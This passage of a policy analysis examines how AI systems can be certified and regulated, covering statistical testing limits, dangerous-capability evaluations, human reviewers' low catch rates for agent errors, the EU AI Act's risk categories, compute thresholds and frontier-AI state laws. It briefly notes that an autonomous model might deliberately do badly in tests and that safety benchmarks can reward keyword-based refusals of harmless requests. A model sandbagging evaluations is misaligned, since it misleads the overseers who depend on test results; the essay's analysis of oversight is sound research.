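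The results depend heavily on those assumptions. *CENTRY* does not measure harm directly, so someone has to specify how bad each outcome is and calibrate the risk ratings against that. *CENTRY* describes its split of risk into three components as a working approximation, and the split leaves out human oversight and where the system is used unless someone adds them. The paper's demonstration is an illustrative example, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real system.

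Any Bayesian method also needs a basis for its starting belief. At moderate limits this belief matters little, because new trials soon outweigh it. At a limit of $10^{-9}$, however, a regulator with a million clean trials would need a starting belief equivalent to almost three billion more. Over 99.9% of the case for the certificate would then rest on judgement about how the developer built the system and how similar systems have behaved.

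## The case that tests cannot certify learned systems

Anyone who infers a failure rate from a test assumes that the system will behave much the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that this assumption is unjustified for deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which large neural networks learn patterns from data. They conclude that regulators cannot establish before release that a deep learning system is safe.

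The argument starts from products that regulators test successfully. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower car stops less violently. Doctors can adjust a drug's dose to a patient's weight without a separate trial for every weight, because pharmacologists know how weight changes the drug's effect. In both cases, a causal theory identifies the variables that matter and lets people apply results from tested cases to untested ones. Nobody has such a theory for a network that relies on billions of learned correlations, so a benchmark, however large, cannot show how the network will behave on new inputs.

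They illustrate this with a toy benchmark for recognising dangerous requests, in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A model could get a perfect score by reacting to that word alone. After release it would refuse a child who wanted help with homework and answer a dangerous request that didn't contain the word. A million more test items with the same quirk would not expose the problem, and on a real benchmark nobody knows which quirks to look for.

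Levy and Perl also tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark. They wrote 20 versions of each request that differed only in details such as punctuation and capital letters. Most models' safety scores varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and one model's varied by as much as 20. For the typical model, 11 of 45 pairs of versions gave significantly different results, when chance alone would produce about two. Levy and Perl describe these as leading models, but all 11 were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

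Newer models look steadier on average. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 75.5 on the original safety questions and 75.2 on reworded ones. But its worst-case score was 53.3, about 20 points below its average across the rewordings and a set of tasks in which it acted as an agent. The average is probably the better guide for ordinary users, who phrase things in many ways, but the worst case matters more with an attacker, who can keep rewording a request until something works.

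### Inference without a causal theory

The comparison with drugs is weaker than the one with cars. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 although researchers still disagree about how it works. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that drugs remain uncertain but argue that when a drug causes harm, scientists can correct their causal theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. They also cite thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. But the US responded to thalidomide mainly by requiring better trial evidence that drugs were safe and effective, without requiring an explanation of why.

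Random sampling also lets us draw conclusions about a model's behavior without knowing what causes it. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* says that if a model passes a hundred tests designed to catch it lying, the tests prove only that it doesn't lie in those hundred scenarios. That is true if the scenarios were chosen by hand. But if they are a random sample of what users ask, passing all hundred shows with 95% confidence that the model lies in fewer than about 3% of conversations.

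The catch is that future use has to resemble the sample. If the system itself stays the same, the worst that a change in use can do is

$$R_{\text{future}} \leq R_{\text{sampled}} + d$$

where $R$ is the failure rate and $d$ is the share of future use that falls outside the sampled mix. If sampling shows a failure rate below 0.1% and 1% of use then changes, the guarantee weakens to 1.1%. To keep a guarantee anywhere near one in 10,000, a regulator would have to know that no more than about one use in 10,000 had changed.

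This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the system always fails on the new inputs. A causal theory would let testers replace that assumption with a better one, as physics does for slower crashes. Without one, they need another reason to think that the new inputs are not much worse than the old. For a network that reads postcodes on envelopes, next month's post will look much like last month's, so sampling works well. For a general-purpose chatbot, the pessimistic assumption is close to the truth, because people keep finding new uses for it and attackers look for inputs on which it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that designers make AI agents so flexible that nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance.

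Stanovsky and colleagues also reply that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will end up fitting it to the test. This is a good objection to any benchmark that developers can reuse. A regulator can prevent some of this overfitting by drawing a fresh sample for each attempt, but an unsafe system could still pass by luck. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 slightly different unsafe versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The regulator would have to limit the number of attempts or demand stronger evidence after each failure.

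Their argument therefore succeeds against a fixed benchmark used to certify a general-purpose system, but not against every test of every learned system.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, take a less absolute position. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, and are mainly concerned with tests for dangerous abilities. Such a test usually replaces the dangerous activity with a simpler proxy task, and evaluators infer from a model's failure at the proxy that it could not do the real thing. That inference rests on three assumptions:

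1. The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy task could not succeed at the dangerous one.
3. The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

The proxy assumption fails if there is another route to the same harm. A model that cannot write working attack code might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. If each of the three assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 73%.

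Developers also use evaluations of weaker "precursor" abilities to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions behind these forecasts. Three extend the list above to future threats and precursors. The other four are that precursors appear before the dangerous ability, that the gap between them is wide enough for a test to fall within it, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

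Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend several of these assumptions for misuse, since experts can work out what a human criminal would try. They are much more doubtful about a model acting on its own, because it might find routes no human has considered or deliberately do badly in tests. They want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts to review them, and development to stop if the justifications are inadequate. They believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would probably have to halt work on the most advanced ("frontier") models. A less strict regulator could still require the published list, which takes little effort to produce and shows where a safety claim is weakest.

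### What drug approval has that AI lacks

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, offer a better explanation of why drug regulation works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) practises what they call approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and the agency can veto it based on the results. Approval regulation requires a clearly defined product, known types of harm, and trials large enough to estimate how often those harms occur. The agency must also be able to see that firms have run the tests. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule does not change after approval, and researchers have studied liver damage from drugs well enough that regulators know how to look for it and estimate its probability.

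Frontier AI meets the conditions poorly. Other companies can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs approval. Regulators also lack an established list of harms, and testers tend to look for ones that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Supervision is imperfect even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

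Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless see value in linking tests to a veto. A firm that needs permission to sell will run tests it would otherwise skip, and a firm with more products on the way has a reason to behave well. But US drug law began in 1906 by giving the government power only to inspect and remove products already on sale. The government started reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Registration and reporting rules for AI could similarly produce the knowledge an approval system needs. The main danger of waiting, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a catastrophic harm might come first and be hard to recover from.

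*Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out an approval scheme for frontier AI, notes that nobody has shown reliable certification strictly requires a numerical estimate of risk. Regulators already approve aircraft software without such an estimate, but they can inspect its code in a way that nobody can inspect a network's learned weights.

### Human approval in place of a certificate

Stanovsky and colleagues would avoid certification altogether. Regulators would decide which uses are too dangerous to leave to AI alone, perhaps including medical devices and border control. For those uses, a person would have to oversee and take responsibility for every AI suggestion, however well the model had performed in tests. For less dangerous uses, such as games and spam filters, developers would warn users how the system can fail, much as cigarette packets carry health warnings. But a general warning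 that the system may make mistakes doesn't help users decide when to double-check it. To write a more useful warning, someone has to know how the system fails, which they learn from tests and incidents.

Human approval has to be measured too. Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, a reviewer catches and corrects a share $c$ of those errors, and the reviewer replaces a share $w$ of correct outputs with wrong ones. The error rate of the two together is

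$$e_{\text{pair}} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time and a human reviewer catches 30% of the errors without introducing any, the error rate falls only to 0.7%. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of the correct outputs, it rises to about 1.7%, which is worse than the system alone. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls for measuring both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

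Recent experiments suggest that human reviewers often have low catch rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the company's coding tool, which can ask users for permission before running a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check blocks safe ones.

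Doctors also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. Because the advice on the other three cases was unaltered, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice the difference between these averages.

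The share of errors that human reviewers catch on one system may not apply to a better one. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs of different people whom commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught some of the false matches, but did worse on those that got through at stricter security settings, because the errors that remain at those settings involve people who look very alike. Catch rates also differed between systems with similar accuracy. The study used the hardest pairs in each range, so reviewers would probably do better on typical errors.

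Better design can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, participants scored 7.6 points higher when they saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three other language models. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a redesigned display made people faster at finding an agent's errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Training may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that 236 West Point cadets over-relied on AI advice less often than comparable members of the public, but the researchers could not prove that training was the reason.

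It may also help to ask for approval less often and at more important moments. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably rejected some harmless plans just because they didn't like them, but the figures suggest that people pay more attention to plans. Timing also matters, since *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person cannot control an irreversible action that an agent has already taken.

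Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate some of this and call for research on interfaces that stop reviewers from becoming a "rubber stamp". Human approval also slows a system down and makes someone accountable, which may be worthwhile even when reviewers catch few errors. But nobody has a causal theory that predicts which AI errors a tired reviewer will miss. A regulator who relies on catch rates therefore has to generalise from tested cases to untested ones, and Stanovsky and colleagues say regulators cannot do that for the AI itself.

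### Perl's two proposals

Gadi Perl co-wrote both *Beyond Benchmarks* and the 2026 proposal for statistical certificates. Levy and Perl cite the earlier paper as proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems, yet they propose a test to certify systems before release. The two positions are compatible if a certificate covers only a declared range of inputs. Sampling can work within that range, and the argument of *Beyond Benchmarks* still applies outside it. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that detects when conditions leave the range and switches to a safe fallback. This would require separate evidence that the monitor recognises unfamiliar conditions.

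The two papers' remedies are harder to reconcile. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists autonomous vehicles among the possible high-risk uses in which a human must stay involved, whatever the test results. Levy and Perl's main example is automatic emergency braking, which is useful because it doesn't wait for the driver's approval. They describe human oversight as limited and prone to automation bias (people's tendency to accept what an automated system tells them), and want to move responsibility from a system's supervisors to its developer. They would keep human oversight as an interim safeguard where certificates do not yet work, so regulators would depend most on human reviewers for the systems they are least able to test, including language models in many of their uses.

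## Regulating by field of use, computing power or company size

Legislators who trust neither tests nor human reviewers to identify dangerous AI systems can use a proxy that is easy to observe, such as a system's field of use, the computing power used to train it, or the size of the company behind it. Driving laws similarly set a minimum age, even though some 15-year-olds would drive more safely than some 40-year-olds, because a police officer can check a driver's age at the roadside but not their judgement.

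The case for proxies is mostly practical. An official can apply one before anyone is harmed, and sometimes before the system exists. Checking is easy and often requires only reading a sales brochure or a set of accounts. A company can also work out in advance whether a rule will cover its product, which under a risk test it would learn only after building it.

A proxy can be wrong quite often and still be worth having. Suppose extra scrutiny costs $B$ per system, and scrutinising a dangerous system prevents harm worth $H$ on average. If a share $p$ of the flagged systems are dangerous, the scrutiny pays for itself when

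$$p \times H > B \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{B}{H}$$

If the cost is €100,000 per flagged system and the prevented harm is €5 million per dangerous one, the benefits cover the costs once 2% of the flagged systems are dangerous. The sorting rule in the earlier example of 1,000 systems would easily meet this threshold, since about 30% of its flags were right. But legislators have to guess $p$, the share of flagged systems that are dangerous, and even if they guess correctly, they learn nothing about the dangerous systems that the proxy misses.

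### Field of use

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some uses (now nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work) and classes others as high-risk. A third category, chatbots and generators of synthetic media, carries transparency duties so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. The Act adds no rules for the remaining systems, such as spam filters. The European Commission says this last group includes the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU.

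The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or toy, or is a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. In the second, the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, so it is high-risk whether or not it ranks them fairly.

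In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules by amending the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
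| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk rules, the core of its risk-based approach, do not. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

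Even after those dates, systems already on the market will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. (Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.) The exemption covers the type and model, so a company can go on selling new copies. This gives companies a reason to leave designs unchanged. The maker of a biased hiring tool could keep selling its 2027 version, while a competitor who redesigned a similar tool to remove the bias might have to meet every requirement.

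#### The exceptions in Article 6

A use on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that its system poses no significant risk if the system does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for an assessment. Systems that profile people can never use this exemption, but a tool that sorts job applications into folders by date could qualify.

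The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons before selling the system, give authorities the documentation if they ask for it, and register the system in an EU database. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept the registration duty but deleted the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system from the database entry. An outside researcher will therefore see which exception a company claims but not why the company thinks it applies.

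The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are fairly strict. They start from a system's intended purpose, which officials determine from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company markets a general-purpose system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising encourages them. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the Commission interprets the four exceptions narrowly in the draft, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. The position on reviewers seems right, given how few errors they caught in the experiments on human approval.

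AI agents made of several cooperating parts also have few ways to avoid the high-risk category. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component can stay outside that category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

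#### Can companies tell which category they are in?

Predictability is one of the main attractions of a proxy, but there is some evidence that this one does not always provide it. In its study *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems from company functions such as human resources under the draft law. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% in its impact assessment. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement.

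The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that these figures predate the Article 6(3) exceptions, and that the systems came mostly from industry and disproportionately from Germany. The exceptions probably moved some systems out of the high-risk group, but they also introduced four phrases whose meaning companies can dispute.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the initiative's research institute, the appliedAI Institute, classified 628 German AI start-ups using lawyers, a language model and manual checks. It could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. If all 69 unclear start-ups were high-risk, the high-risk share would be about 34%. That is a much narrower range than in 2023, but the samples are too different to show that the law has become clearer. The study also classified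 only the riskiest use of each start-up's technology, so its figures do not show what share of AI systems are high-risk.

In both studies, the researchers compared product descriptions with legal text, which is the right way to find out how many systems the Act covers. Neither study assessed how dangerous any of these systems are. Someone would have to examine the systems themselves to learn whether the Act covers the right ones.

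#### Ebers's critique

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that central parts of the Act are not based on risk. He objects that it regulates a system's possible harms without weighing them against its benefits. He also finds little empirical evidence for the choice of high-risk uses. Because the Act uses categories fixed in advance, it regulates a harmless system in a listed field more strictly than a harmful one in an unlisted field.

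Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, although a biased pricing model could hurt drivers too. If a scan-reading system missed 2% of tumours and doctors missed 4%, the system's better record would not change its risk category.

Ebers would keep the Act and thinks the EU can bring it closer to its stated aim with tools it already contains. The Commission can interpret the categories in its guidelines, change the Annex III list and the exceptions, and ask for standards that match the burden to the actual risk.

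His complaint about evidence is the hardest to answer, since the Commission has never presented a method for calculating the risks it ranks. His complaint about closed categories is less convincing. Judging each system individually would require risk measurements that regulators lack, and companies would lose whatever predictability they now have. Article 6(3) is already a compromise between a fixed list and individual judgement, and the draft guidelines suggest that the Commission wants to apply it narrowly.

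The EU has since used some of these tools, though not quite as Ebers intended. Under the Omnibus, an AI feature that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, so software that shortens the wait for a lift should not count. The EU also moved machinery to separate rules and let the Commission drop requirements that duplicate other product law. But the EU justifies the changes to the high-risk rules by pointing to compliance costs, legal clarity and delays in standards, without citing data on which systems have caused harm.

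Nobody knows how many dangerous systems the list misses or how many harmless ones it covers. National authorities are best placed to check the exempted systems, because they can demand a provider's documents and could examine a random sample. Systems outside Annex III are harder to assess. A text-only companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, for instance, would normally have to disclose that it is a machine, but its maker would have no reason to enter it in the high-risk database. The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses to it, but it will need evidence from fields in which the Act requires companies to report very little.

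### Computing power

Regulating by field of use works badly for a model that can be used in almost any field, so legislators have turned to a property of the model itself. They chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computing power. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$. President Trump revoked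 the order in January 2025, but three states have since written the same figure into law.

There are two common ways to count. From a model's design, the estimate for a standard language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to just over $10^{25}$.

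The other way is to calculate the total from the hardware used. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. It will reach $10^{25}$ operations in 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, and $10^{26}$ costs about $140 million. Companies track chip-hours because they pay for them, and a regulator can check the figure against invoices. The Act's recitals count later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one training run into stages.

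Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best case for using training compute as a proxy for risk. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts almost every small company and university. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to determine what safeguards a model needs.

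#### How many models it catches

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least $10^{25}$ FLOP. The true number is probably higher, because companies often keep their compute figures secret. When they do, Epoch estimates compute partly from a model's benchmark scores. This is reasonable for counting models, but using those entries to test whether compute predicts ability would be circular.

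Far fewer models exceed $10^{26}$. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, published by the law firm Crowell & Moring in July 2026, put the current number at "only a handful".

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of $10^{25}$ by the end of 2028. Many of them will be well behind the best models of the day. The paper also considers a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, but whether a company was regulated would depend on what its competitors had trained, which it might not know.

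#### Cheaper training, distillation and thinking time

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to justify a fixed threshold. Three developments support this argument to different degrees.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ four years later, and the $14 million run would cost about $220,000 even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is rough, and its range of 5 to 14 months implies that the compute needed would fall over four years by a factor of anywhere from 11 to nearly 800.

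For example, according to the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time, on several mathematics and coding tests.

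A fixed threshold therefore gets worse over time. It covers more ordinary models as companies spend more on training, and misses a growing number of capable ones as training becomes more efficient. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but aggravate the second. The defenders' best reply is that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. If so, the threshold can help regulators spot a dangerous ability early and give them some time to prepare before small developers can reproduce it, although it will not show which small developers have done so.

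*Distillation*, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, shortens that time. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.8% for R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU trigger. The rules also count the compute used to generate the examples, which is small too, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and distillation on this scale uses far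 less.

Training compute also leaves out how people use a model. Many systems now do better if they work on a problem for longer or make several attempts. A user who can afford hundreds of attempts at a cyberattack may get one that works, while a user who asks the same model once probably gets nothing. Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this, because a regulator cannot learn a user's budget from a training record, although a cloud provider can see it.

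The state laws also lack a separate, lower trigger for specialised models. The 2023 executive order had one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was set at $10^{23}$ operations, a thousand times lower than the general trigger, because the order's drafters worried that a small model could be dangerous in that field.

Nobody has measured the error rate of compute thresholds either, but doing so would be easier than for the EU's list of uses. Only a few dozen models are above the threshold, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents about them and run its own evaluations. Many models below the threshold are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a government institute or university could test a random sample for dangerous abilities. To the extent that the tests are accurate, this would show how many hazards the threshold misses. The sample would exclude closed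 models from small companies and models that developers use only internally.

### Company size

The third proxy is the size of the company that develops the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Much of what could go wrong depends on how the company behaves: whether it protects its models from theft, what it lets them do inside the company before release, and how it decides that one is ready. Rules triggered by a single model's training compute are poorly suited to these risks, especially when much of a company's progress comes from later training and from letting models think longer during use. A rule covering large developers applies however they make their models more capable, and it exempts small developers and the many businesses that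 only use AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the trigger on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. California, New York and Illinois have chosen revenue instead, while keeping the compute threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Illinois counts revenue from the previous calendar year and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), includes affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Skadden adds that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. At the rental prices above, most models over $10^{26}$ operations would meet that condition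 today, but fewer will as computing gets cheaper.

A law that applies only to companies above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold covers fewer harmless companies. A supermarket chain with billions in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But requiring both also misses more of the dangerous developers. If each test alone would catch 80% of them, and the two tests were independent, requiring both would catch only 64%. Requiring either would catch 96%, but would also cover the supermarket.

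Revenue also lags behind capability. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but sold nothing yet could train one of the most capable models in the world and still face only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which is based on research spending, would cover that start-up. This is a good reason to prefer it, although accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research. Neither measure would cover a small team that distils a large model and publishes the result.

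How much the number of users matters depends on the harm. If a system fails once per million uses, a start-up with 10,000 uses a day causes a failure roughly every 100 days, while a service with a billion daily uses causes 1,000 a day. For ordinary failures like these, regulators should probably start with the large companies, even if their systems are somewhat safer. The number of users matters much less if the worry is that one person will use a model to make a weapon, because the start-up's model would be enough.

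Few companies can meet both conditions, because so few models exceed $10^{26}$, and those companies are all easy to identify. It is unknown whether they are the dangerous ones. The state agencies will mostly receive information from developers the laws already cover, so they cannot learn from it how many dangerous developers the laws miss. To estimate that number, a state would need to sample developers below the thresholds, or at least record the company's size and the model's training compute whenever someone reports a serious incident.

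## Regulating the developer's own risk management

Regulators can use compute and revenue thresholds to decide which developers to regulate, but not what to ask of them. California, New York and Illinois largely let the developers decide that themselves. A large developer must work out how its models could cause a catastrophe, write and publish a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan. The EU asks for much the same from developers of the largest general-purpose models.

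Coglianese and Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They argued that when factories differ and the harm is hard to measure, a regulator may do better to make each factory study its own dangers and plan against them. Telling factories which filter to install works if they are alike enough for one filter to suit them all, and capping what comes out of the chimney works if inspectors can measure it cheaply.

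That description fits frontier AI well. The developer knows what went into the training data, what the internal tests found and what its staff do with unreleased models, and the regulator mostly doesn't. A plan can cover a danger nobody had foreseen when the legislature voted, and the developer can revise it in a week. An inspector can also check many promises without knowing any failure rate. If a company promises that no single employee can copy its model, the inspector can ask to see the access controls. Once the plan is public, an employee who thinks managers have broken it can cite it.

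### Where it has worked

Food safety is the usual example of this approach working. In the 1990s US regulators began requiring seafood and meat plants to list the points at which food could become contaminated, set a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature), record the readings, and decide in advance what to do when a reading was out of range. Food scientists know how heat kills bacteria, so a temperature log is good evidence of safety. Meat inspectors also tested samples for salmonella, which could reveal flaws in a plant's plan.

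Statistical evidence on this kind of regulation comes from pollution control. Fourteen US states required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere and found larger falls in toxic releases where planning was compulsory, although the effect lasted only about six years. Bennear could make this comparison because US factories already had to report their releases by weight. Planning also often saved factories money, because they had paid for the chemicals they were wasting.

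Plans can also be worthless. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the US government approved a BP spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the animals to protect.

Regulating a developer's own risk management seems to require someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and at least occasional checks on outcomes. AI has few equivalents of the temperature logs and salmonella tests used in food safety. Outcomes are hard to measure, which is a reason to regulate planning but also makes it hard to tell whether the planning helps.

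### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause such an incident, what it does to prevent one, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

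The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is more specific than the Act. Signatories must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For each, they must define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which levels they will accept.

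| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 (AI Act enforcement from August 2026) |
| Who sees the plan | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
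| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

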